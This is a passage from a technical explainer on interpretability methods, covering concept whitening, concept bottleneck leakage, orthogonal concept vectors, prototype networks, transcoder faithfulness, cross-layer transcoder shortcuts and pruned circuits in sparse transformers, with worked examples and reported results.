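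The method still needs the right rule for exchanging parts. An attribute latent can only replace its counterpart, since a face needs exactly one nose, while an object latent can replace any other. Using the object rule on Shapes3D reduced the disentanglement score from 0.887 to 0.127. Using the attribute rule on scenes with several objects reduced the accuracy of predicting their shapes from 87% to 65%.

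### When "different" examples share a class

Jung and colleagues check the match between codes with a *contrastive* loss, a kind of loss that makes a similar assumption about examples. It pulls an example towards a partner known to match it, called the positive, and pushes it away from other examples, called negatives. A common form is

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the positive, sᵢ is the similarity to negative i, and τ sets how much the loss concentrates on close matches. Without labels, the negatives are usually just other examples in the batch. Some of them will be *false negatives*, which belong to the same class as the original example. With ten equally common classes and 63 random negatives, about six are false on average. With 1,000 classes, only about one example in 16 has any, but with 4,095 negatives nearly every example does.

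Even one false negative can matter, because the loss pushes hardest against the most similar negatives. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.7 to a photograph of another dog and 0 to each of 62 unrelated photographs, and all 63 are treated as negatives. With τ = 0.1, the push on each negative is proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), so the other dog receives about 95% of the total push.

Whether this separates the class depends on how the positives are made. Suppose a fraction a² of each code's squared length represents "dog", and the rest represents details of the individual photo. The codes of two different dog photos then have a similarity of a². If the positive is a lightly edited copy that keeps all those details, its similarity to the original is 1 for any a, so shrinking the "dog" part lowers the loss. If the editing removes the details but keeps the dog recognizable, the positive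 also has a similarity of a², and enlarging the "dog" part lowers the loss. In that case, false negatives keep the loss from reaching zero but don't push the class apart.

Measurements from Jung and colleagues show that a contrastive loss can improve disentanglement even when some negatives share a factor. Shapes3D has four object shapes, so about a quarter of random negatives have the same shape as any given image, yet adding the loss raised the disentanglement score from 0.224 to 0.887. The loss compares whole codes, so two images with the same shape can keep the same shape latent and differ in the others. A contrastive loss on the shape latent alone could separate them only by giving them different shape latents.

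One correction, *debiased contrastive learning*, estimates how much of the push comes from false negatives and subtracts it. If a fraction ρ of random examples share the class, the average over true negatives is

(average over random examples − ρ × average over positives) / (1 − ρ)

This requires choosing a value for ρ, and the right value depends on the concept. A photograph of a corgi and one of another dog breed are false negatives for "dog" but true negatives for "corgi", so no single value of ρ is right for both.

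## What happens when named concepts are forced onto separate axes?

If someone has already named and labeled the concepts, a network doesn't have to discover them, and its designer can give each one its own axis. The designer still has to decide how to handle concepts that overlap.

### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, the layer by Chen and colleagues that appeared in the first section, replaces a normalization layer in an image classifier. It works as follows:

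1. *Center.* Subtract the average activation.
2. *Decorrelate.* Multiply by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The new coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. *Rotate.* Rotating these coordinates leaves them uncorrelated, so choose the rotation that gives examples of each named concept the highest average value on that concept's axis.

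The layer can go into an existing classifier with one more pass through the training data. On a scene recognition task, it changed the accuracy of four classifiers by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The second step causes trouble when concepts are correlated. Suppose the activations consist of just foot length s₁ and height s₂, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 as before. Symmetric whitening, the version that Chen and colleagues use, sets W = Σ^(−1/2) and gives

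u₁ = 1.49s₁ − 0.75s₂

u₂ = 1.49s₂ − 0.75s₁

These axes are uncorrelated, but neither represents a single concept. The first, u₁, has a correlation of 0.894 with foot length and 0.447 with height. Among people with the same foot length, u₁ falls as height rises. Someone who read u₁ as foot length would conclude that a tall person with average feet had small feet.

Rotation can't align both axes with their concepts. If we treat correlations as cosines, foot length and height are 37 degrees apart, while the axes have to be 90 degrees apart. Dividing the error evenly leaves each axis 26.6 degrees from its concept, which is a correlation of 0.894. The first axis could match foot length exactly, but the second would then have a correlation of only 0.6 with height. The rotation step produces the even split because 0.894 + 0.894 is more than 1 + 0.6. Training the rest of the network doesn't help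 either, since no two uncorrelated latents can have a higher average correlation with these concepts.

The damage is much smaller for weak correlations. In the example of 1,000 photographs, "airplane" and "sky" have a correlation of 0.30, so each whitened axis would have a correlation of 0.988 with its own concept and 0.152 with the other.

Chen and colleagues say full decorrelation may be too strict for "airplane" and "sky", and suggest a *block-diagonal* version. It would group concepts into broad topics and decorrelate only the topics, so axes within a topic could correlate. "Airplane" and "sky" could then share a block. They left this for future work, and someone would still have to choose the topics.

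Some of the paper's pictures suggest that the "airplane" axis also responds to typical backgrounds. In an early layer, the images with the highest values on it mostly showed white or gray objects against blue, and a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed". A photograph of a sunset rose on the "airplane" axis in deeper layers. The paper's suggested explanation is that the network may use sky to detect airplanes.

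### Why the purity score missed the mixing

Chen and colleagues measured an axis's purity by how well it ranks examples of its concept above examples of 79 other concepts. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a random example of the concept has a higher value on the axis than a random example of another concept. Whitened axes generally scored higher than the concept directions found by other methods. But the test images were crops around single labeled objects, so the test is less informative about concepts that appear together.

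Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a more basic problem: an axis aligned with one concept can still contain information about others. They trained a whitened network on handwritten digits from 1 to 6 to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but gave "is a 3" no axis and left the other six axes unassigned. Both aligned axes had AUC scores above 0.9. Yet a small separate network could predict any of the three concepts from any single axis with over 95% accuracy.

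The score didn't reflect this because an "axis" in an image network is a grid of values, one for each region of the image. The AUC calculation reduces the grid to a single number, while the separate network used the whole grid. Decorrelation doesn't prevent the mixing either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

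The 95% is less striking than it sounds, since always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The result also comes from one training run that Mahinpei and colleagues selected for its high purity scores, and most runs didn't score that high. Selecting such a run makes sense for showing that a high score doesn't guarantee purity, but we can't tell from it how typical the mixing is.

They also found that the classifier's final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the task. The unassigned axes may have carried some of the information about the digit 2. Hidden information in the grids probably doesn't explain the difference in weights, because the final layer received only one average per axis.

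### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* assigns concepts to latents without decorrelating them. One part of the network predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing color and bill shape, from the input, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. Users can see which concepts led to a decision and can *intervene* by correcting a concept the model got wrong.

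The explanation is misleading if the latents carry information beyond their concepts, which is called *leakage*. Most bottlenecks pass on a graded score for each concept instead of a yes or no, which leaves room for extra information. In an extreme test, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on digits that included no fours or fives. The true concept labels were always "no", so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The second part of the model still distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, because it used concept scores that varied with the general shape of the digit.

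An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another test, three independent numbers could each be positive or negative, and the label was whether at least two were positive. With the true signs of only two numbers, the best possible AUC for the label is 0.875. A bottleneck with latents for only those two signs reached 0.999, so it must have passed on information about the third. Each latent predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information. Even with a complete list, each latent predicted the other two signs with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Adding a spare latent to the incomplete list didn't reliably help, because training often failed to use it for the missing concept.

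In this test, the signs were independent, so any information a latent gave about another concept had to be leakage. In real data, "bald" and "beard" are correlated, so even a correct "bald" latent gives some information about "beard". A fair measure has to check whether the latent gives more information about "beard" than the true "bald" label does.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use two measures of this kind in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* The *oracle impurity score* compares how well the learned latents predict each concept with how well the true labels do, so ordinary correlation doesn't count against a model. To compute the leakage score, they add concepts one at a time, starting with those least correlated with the task label. At each step, they compare a classifier that uses the model's concept scores with one that uses the true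 concept labels. The leakage score ranges from 0, when the model's concept scores never give an advantage, to 1.

A standard bottleneck trained on human labels had a leakage score of 0.41 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 0.18 on Shapes3D and 0.10 on CUB, a set of bird photographs. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, the "big lips" and "bald" latents seemed to leak most. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, because a graded score can record how bald someone is, unlike a yes-or-no label. On Shapes3D, the concepts were enough to determine the task label, so an incomplete list of concepts can't explain the leakage there.

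Low leakage doesn't mean the concepts are right, either. One bottleneck that used labels from a vision-language model scored only 0.01 for leakage on CUB, but its concepts matched the human labels much less closely than the standard model's did.

### Bottlenecks that let concepts depend on each other

Several newer designs explicitly model the dependence between concepts. An *autoregressive* bottleneck predicts concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions to make each new one. A *stochastic* bottleneck predicts a joint distribution over all concepts, including their correlations. An *energy-based* bottleneck scores how well combinations of concepts and labels fit together.

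This matters most for interventions. Suppose a stochastic bottleneck produces uncertain scores for "airplane" and "sky", with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. If a user raises the "airplane" score by 2 standard deviations, the expected "sky" score rises by 1.6 standard deviations. This is sensible when the user is correcting a mistake, since an "airplane" score that was too low suggests that the "sky" score was too low as well. It is wrong when the user wants to know how the prediction would change if the airplane were replaced and the background stayed the same, because that requires changing one score without the other.

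*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) compares these designs after leaving some relevant factors off the concept list. It measures leakage as the share of the uncertainty about the missing factors that the latents remove, beyond what the true concept labels already remove.

| Design | Leakage, MPI3D | Leakage, Shapes3D | Leakage, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy, MPI3D | Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
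|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 100.0% | 72.1% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 73.8% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 68.9% |
| Stochastic | 24.3% | 21.8% | 18.3% | 24.2% | 62.3% |
| Energy-based | 25.2% | 47.1% | 18.1% | 99.9% | 74.4% |
| Minimal, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 24.9% | 70.5% |

Modeling dependence did not by itself reduce leakage. The autoregressive and stochastic latents leaked about as much as the standard ones, but these designs have another bottleneck after the latents that keeps most of the extra information from reaching the label. Their accuracy on MPI3D was 24%, compared with 99.9% for the standard bottleneck, so the standard bottleneck's accuracy must have come largely from information outside its list of concepts.

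The last row is Almudévar and colleagues' own design, the *minimal* bottleneck. It penalizes each latent for its squared distance from a fixed value, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when absent. A latent that meets this target contains no information beyond its label, but two latents can still be as correlated as their concepts are. In this respect the design resembles Funke and colleagues' conditional penalty, and it avoids the problem with whitening. The penalty removed all the measured leakage on the two artificial datasets but hardly any on CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs.

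Leakage can also make interventions counterproductive. Correcting a concept in a standard bottleneck usually means setting its latent to a typical high or low value, which also erases any other information the latent carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts this way could increase a standard bottleneck's errors. Interventions worked better in the autoregressive and stochastic designs, and best in minimal bottlenecks with a weak or moderate penalty. On a set of animal photographs where every design leaked very little, interventions worked about equally well in all the designs.

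### Orthogonal concept vectors

One can also leave the network alone and only change how one looks for concepts in it. A *concept activation vector* is a direction that points from the activations of examples without a concept towards those of examples with it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit all the vectors together with the loss

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

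L_CAV measures how well each vector accounts for its concept's examples. The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities. The second term is zero when the vectors are all orthogonal to each other.

Unlike whitening, an orthogonality penalty allows the concepts themselves to be correlated in the data. Suppose a network represents "beard" and "necktie" with orthogonal directions b and n of length 1. Each concept is present in half the photographs, and their correlation is 0.8. The usual vector for "beard" then points along b + 0.8n, because bearded men in the photographs often wear neckties. The vector for "necktie" points along n + 0.8b, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.98. The nearest pair of orthogonal directions is b and n, so here the penalty corrects the error caused by the correlation in the data.

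But if the concepts are independent and the network's own directions for them are 60 degrees apart, like those for Spanish and Portuguese in the earlier example, the usual vectors are correct, and full orthogonality rotates each one 15 degrees away from its correct direction. The penalty can't distinguish these cases because its only input in both is a pair of similar vectors.

On CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and on average they detected their concepts about as well as before. A small penalty improved detection slightly, but a very large one reduced it drastically. The effect also varied between concepts. In one classifier, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". CelebA's labels also include "gray hair", "receding hairline" and "bags under eyes", so a direction orthogonal to all of these may have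 lost part of what "young" means. But detection can also worsen when a vector stops using evidence from correlated concepts, which is what the penalty is meant to achieve. The detection score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Editing gives better evidence for the method. When Erogullari and colleagues edited pictures of faces with the usual "necktie" vector, it sometimes also added a mustache or eyeglasses, while the orthogonal vector added only the necktie in the examples they show. In a controlled test, they trained a classifier for blond hair on photographs with a date stamped on 40% of the blond ones and 0.5% of the others, so it learned to use the date stamp. A white box appeared in 50% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the rest. Removing the date stamp's usual vector from the activations helped slightly on stamped photographs but made the classifier much worse on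 clean ones, while removing the orthogonal vector worked well on both.

For this test they increased the penalty's weight 100-fold on selected pairs. Setting the weight for individual pairs could also protect those that should stay similar, but the user has to know which pairs those are.

### Prototypes that must belong to one class

Some classifiers explain a decision by comparing parts of an image with *prototypes*, which are typical parts from the training images. For example, a classifier might recognize a woodpecker because its head looks like the head of a woodpecker it has seen before. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which gives each class ten prototypes of its own. Its training loss is

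classification error + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep

The cluster term, Clst, is the average squared distance between an image's best-matching part and the nearest prototype of its own class. The separation term, Sep, is *minus* the same distance for prototypes of other classes. Training therefore pulls parts of an image towards prototypes of the right class and pushes them away from those of other classes.

This makes each prototype distinctive but discourages concepts that classes share. Suppose two species both have a bright belly. If their belly prototypes and all the belly patches had the same representation, both terms would be zero. Moving the two species' belly representations a distance d apart would lower the separation term to −d², even though the bellies look the same. The paper acknowledges that the loss penalizes prototypes for shared concepts, and presents this as a way to learn what is characteristic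 of each class.

On bird photographs, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks. These figures are for the whole design, so they don't measure how much the separation term reduces accuracy.

*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) shows more directly how separating concepts affects meaning. The researchers found prototypes that looked alike to people but were far apart in the network's representation. They identified such pairs by comparing how strongly two prototypes responded to each training image, instead of using the distance between them. In one case, their method merged 18 prototypes from 17 species that all showed a belly brighter than the wings. Someone reading the original explanations would have seen 18 separate concepts.

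Merging didn't reduce accuracy compared with a ProtoPNet trained with the same number of prototypes:

| Network | Prototypes | ProtoPNet | Shared from the start | Separate, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.6% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.5% | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.2% | 37.6% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.8% | 68.2% | 76.5% |

Sharing prototypes from the start worked worst, so separation may still help as a stage of training. But the merged models began with 2,000 prototypes, which may explain some of their advantage.

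Penalties *within* a class are instead meant to reduce duplication. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) makes the parts of a class's prototypes orthogonal because the network otherwise often learned the same part more than once. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) uses a similar penalty and reports a significant improvement over ProtoPNet, but it also changed the similarity measure and other settings.

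Other designs relax the separation between classes. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019), which uses one prototype per class, argues that unrelated classes should be further apart than related ones. Directly copying the similarities between the class names' word vectors kept the prototypes from separating well, so the method preserves only the order of those similarities. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes ST-ProtoPNet, which keeps the usual far-apart prototypes and adds "support" prototypes near the boundary between classes, where the classes look most alike.

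*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the axes before training. Each class gets its own set of orthogonal axes, one for each prototype. In each region of the image, the scores of all classes' prototypes must add up to 1, so if a bright belly fits the prototypes of two species equally well, neither can score above 0.5 there. Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than the same networks achieve without prototypes, so the constraint doesn't seem to hurt classification. But the design can't represent the belly as one concept that both species share.

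## Can a sparse explanation describe the wrong mechanism?

Most of the methods covered so far describe what a network's activations contain. Many researchers use *transcoders* to study how the network computes one activation from another. These are sparse networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder usually replaces a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), the part of a language model's layer that transforms the activation at each word separately.

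Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders by minimizing

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z is its list of latents. They wanted to avoid a difficulty with SAEs. If there is one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a latent in the first affects a latent in the second through a huge number of neurons, and the strength of the effect changes with the input. A latent for Polish surnames might matter in one sentence and not in the next. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of latent i on latent j in a later layer is

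zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and eⱼ is the encoder direction of latent j. Only zᵢ depends on the input, so dᵢ · eⱼ describes the connection in general. By following such connections back from the model's answer, researchers build a *circuit*, a small network of latents that together produce a behavior.

Transcoders are about as easy to interpret as SAEs. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Faithfulness is harder to establish, because a transcoder is a second network that may produce the same outputs in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Two networks that work differently may also give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

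A transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because each transcoder replaces one layer and has to match the real activations at that point. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong within a single layer.

### A latent for one repeated input

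Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The layer treats every coordinate separately, so a faithful transcoder needs two latents per coordinate. Olah trained a transcoder on inputs whose coordinates were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these latents.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new latent that was active on p and wrote p to the output, and the latents for the first three coordinates stopped being active on p. This is a form of composition, and it is wrong here because the real layer does nothing special with p.

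The error requires both the repetition and a sparsity penalty. Reconstructing p takes either three separate latents or the one special latent. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active latent adds λ to the loss, using the special latent lowers the average loss per input by 2λr. This reduction is zero without a sparsity penalty, because the separate latents already reconstruct p perfectly, and tiny without repetition, because the special latent is almost never used. Olah varied both the repetition and the penalty and found that whether the special latent formed depended on their product, which fits this calculation.

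A hand-built example shows how such a transcoder can fail. Suppose no input is negative. The special latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the latent for the first coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with matching latents for the second and third. With these four latents, the transcoder matches the real layer exactly on p and on every input where at most one of the three coordinates is nonzero. But on (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) all four are inactive, so the transcoder outputs zeros where the real layer outputs 0.6 in each coordinate. If such inputs are rare in the training data, they will barely raise the average error.

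A latent for one repeated input can be correct, because language models memorize some passages and a faithful transcoder should have latents for those. But the latent looks the same whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy also compares how the two networks respond to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. At p, raising x₁ in the real layer raises only y₁. In the hand-built transcoder, only the special latent is active at p, so a small increase in x₁ raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ equally. Six of the nine entries for the first three coordinates are therefore wrong, although the output at p is exactly right.

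*Jacobian matching* adds this difference to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the right answer on average. In the absolute-value model, this removed the special latent, though the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly distorted.

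A transcoder can pass this test without describing the right mechanism. For example, the latent ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x₁ = 1 but a slope of 10, so it can correct the Jacobian there while adding almost nothing to the L1 penalty. Olah saw this happen and reduced it with a penalty closer to L0. A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable either. If a network stores one concept across ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will include faint responses for those other concepts, and a good explanation should probably leave them out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, and the successful test used one very simple layer.

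The Jacobians of real transcoders are a poor match for those of the layers they imitate. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured the match on an 18-layer language model and found that it seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger. Sparsity itself limits the match, because a transcoder with k active latents can respond to small changes in at most k independent ways. If a layer responds equally strongly in 1,000 independent ways, the Jacobian of a transcoder with 64 active latents can have a cosine similarity with the layer's of at most √(64/1000), or about 0.25. Lindsey and colleagues got a much better match at the same L0 by replacing latents with small linear maps, each of which can respond in many ways at once.

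Olah divides criticisms of SAEs and transcoders into those about faithfulness and those about simplicity. The special latent is unfaithful because it gives the wrong mechanism, while describing a smooth curve with dozens of latents may only be needlessly complicated. Olah considers unfaithfulness more serious because a person can still learn true things from a complicated explanation.

In some cases, it is hard to tell whether an explanation describes the wrong mechanism or is just needlessly complex. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders represent addition with a table of latents for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". They call the table accurate in some sense but inefficient, and cite evidence that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. If so, the table gives the right sums but misdescribes how the model computes them, which seems worse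 than a lack of simplicity. Olah accepts that many concerns involve both problems.

### Shortcuts across layers

A *cross-layer transcoder* can depart further from the real mechanism. Each of its latents reads the activation at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used this design because language models often carry the same concept through many layers, strengthening it along the way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in layer 1. In the circuits for one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

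The shorter, cross-layer version is easier to read but may leave out part of the language model's mechanism. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the language model does this too, the cross-layer version is unfaithful. When they changed activations in both the language model and its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers.

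*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the design on a network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network works in two steps, one per layer:

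1. e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
2. i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For example, if a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1 and the answer i is 1.

They trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The second layer of the per-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active latents in its second layer. Its first layer had become a lookup table of eight latents. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and canceled the matching intermediate values. A circuit built from these latents would show the answer coming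 straight from the inputs, but cutting the connection between the real network's layers destroys the answer.

A count of active latents shows why sparsity can favor a table. Over the 16 inputs, a latent for each of e, f, g, h and i gives an average L0 of 1.25. A table could instead have one latent for each of the 12 inputs on which any of these values is nonzero, for an average of 0.75. Part of this saving is ordinary composition. A per-layer transcoder could also use a table for the first step, but it would still need a latent for the second, so its average would be 1.00. (The trained table was less economical, with about two active latents per input.)

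Writing to extra layers costs little. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for a latent with activation a is

λ tanh(c‖W‖a)

where c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all the latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector. Nine directions of length 1 joined this way have a length of 3, not 9, and tanh also levels off as its input grows. If ca = 1, a latent that writes to one layer costs 0.76λ, and one that writes to nine layers costs 0.995λ. Nine separate latents would cost 6.9λ. With TopK there is no charge for extra directions at all.

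### Do language models show the same shortcuts?

If early latents can reproduce later layers' outputs with almost no extra sparsity penalty, cross-layer transcoders should have more active latents in early layers. The researchers found this in the small version of GPT-2, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced the most likely next word back through circuits for dozens of prompts. Nearly all of the contribution to that word came from the first two layers when they used the cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread across the layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

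The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same sentence. The MIT software license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer transcoders, Gemma appeared to predict "sell" by combining a general preference for present-tense verbs, which comes from the preceding list, with a preference for words about selling. The verb latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorization.

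The verb latents are good evidence that the cross-layer transcoder missed something in the model. They don't show that the rest of the per-layer account is right, because nobody knows Gemma's true circuit for this sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table here.

Results from a larger model only partly fit the theory. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. For each word or word piece, they ranked the latents of all layers together and kept the 360 with the highest scores, so the number of active latents could differ between layers. The middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct, had the most active latents, peaking at an average of 14.4 in layer 16. The last layer averaged only 0.9, partly because earlier latents could write to it. Some early layers also had more than their difficulty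 would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3, which Zhuo and colleagues connect to the small penalty for extra decoders. Early latents therefore seem to do some of the later layers' work, but the extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer isn't universal.

The researchers prefer to fix this by penalizing the decoder direction at each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of writing to one. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen model saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

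### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs match?

Another commenter on the XOR study wanted a test on new inputs, such as numbers between −1 and 1. The commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior in new situations. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but said it would not settle the question, because two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly using different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

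Their own example supports this reply. Four more first-layer latents can replace the second-layer latent for i, while the first-layer latents for e, f, g and h stay the same. One of the four is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others reverse the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. All four write to i. This one-step version matches every output of both real layers for all inputs between −1 and 1, so the commenter's test would not detect it. Testing inputs outside that range would reveal the difference. With a = 3, b = −3 and c = d = 0, the real network gives 4 for i and the one-step version gives 6.

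Changing an intermediate value also reveals the difference, without unusual inputs. With a and c true and b and d false, setting e to zero between the real layers changes the answer from 1 to 0. The shortcut's answer stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e. The shortcut is therefore good enough for predicting answers to ordinary inputs, but not for checking whether a model carries out an intermediate step or for changing that step.

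### When pruning creates the circuit

A researcher can make the network itself sparse instead of using a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which a person might be able to follow.

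To find the circuit for a task, researchers gave every node (a single neuron or channel) an on-off switch, then trained the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that were switched off were fixed at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit, for closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

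One circuit also led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. The circuit determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The unpruned model made that mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

A later replication on small models trained on simple stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But it also showed several ways pruning can produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use.

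One test compared a normal task with a nonsense version of it. The normal task was to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the nonsense task right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar result on the normal task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task.

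Canceled contributions could explain this. Suppose ten nodes push the model towards "is" after male names, and ten others push equally hard against it. The full model then shows no preference, but switching off the second ten leaves a circuit that produces "is". Normalization can also contribute. Pruning makes activations smaller, and the model's final normalization step scales them back up, so a signal that was weak in the full model can determine the circuit's output.

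Pruning could also change a node's role. One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one circuit for pronouns, a head that originally attended to the person's name attended equally to every word after pruning. The circuit still worked because the nodes it used were nearly inactive on all words except names.

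These differences affected the answers on new prompts. In another task, the model read phrases like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gave the right answer. The original model can't have relied on that rule, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target error, but many of these had found the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

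The replication's author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The author also fixed switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their average activation, because this usually gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have been more faithful, even if that meant using around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues checked their main examples by hand and acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their correct prediction about long lists is better evidence for that circuit than its small size is.

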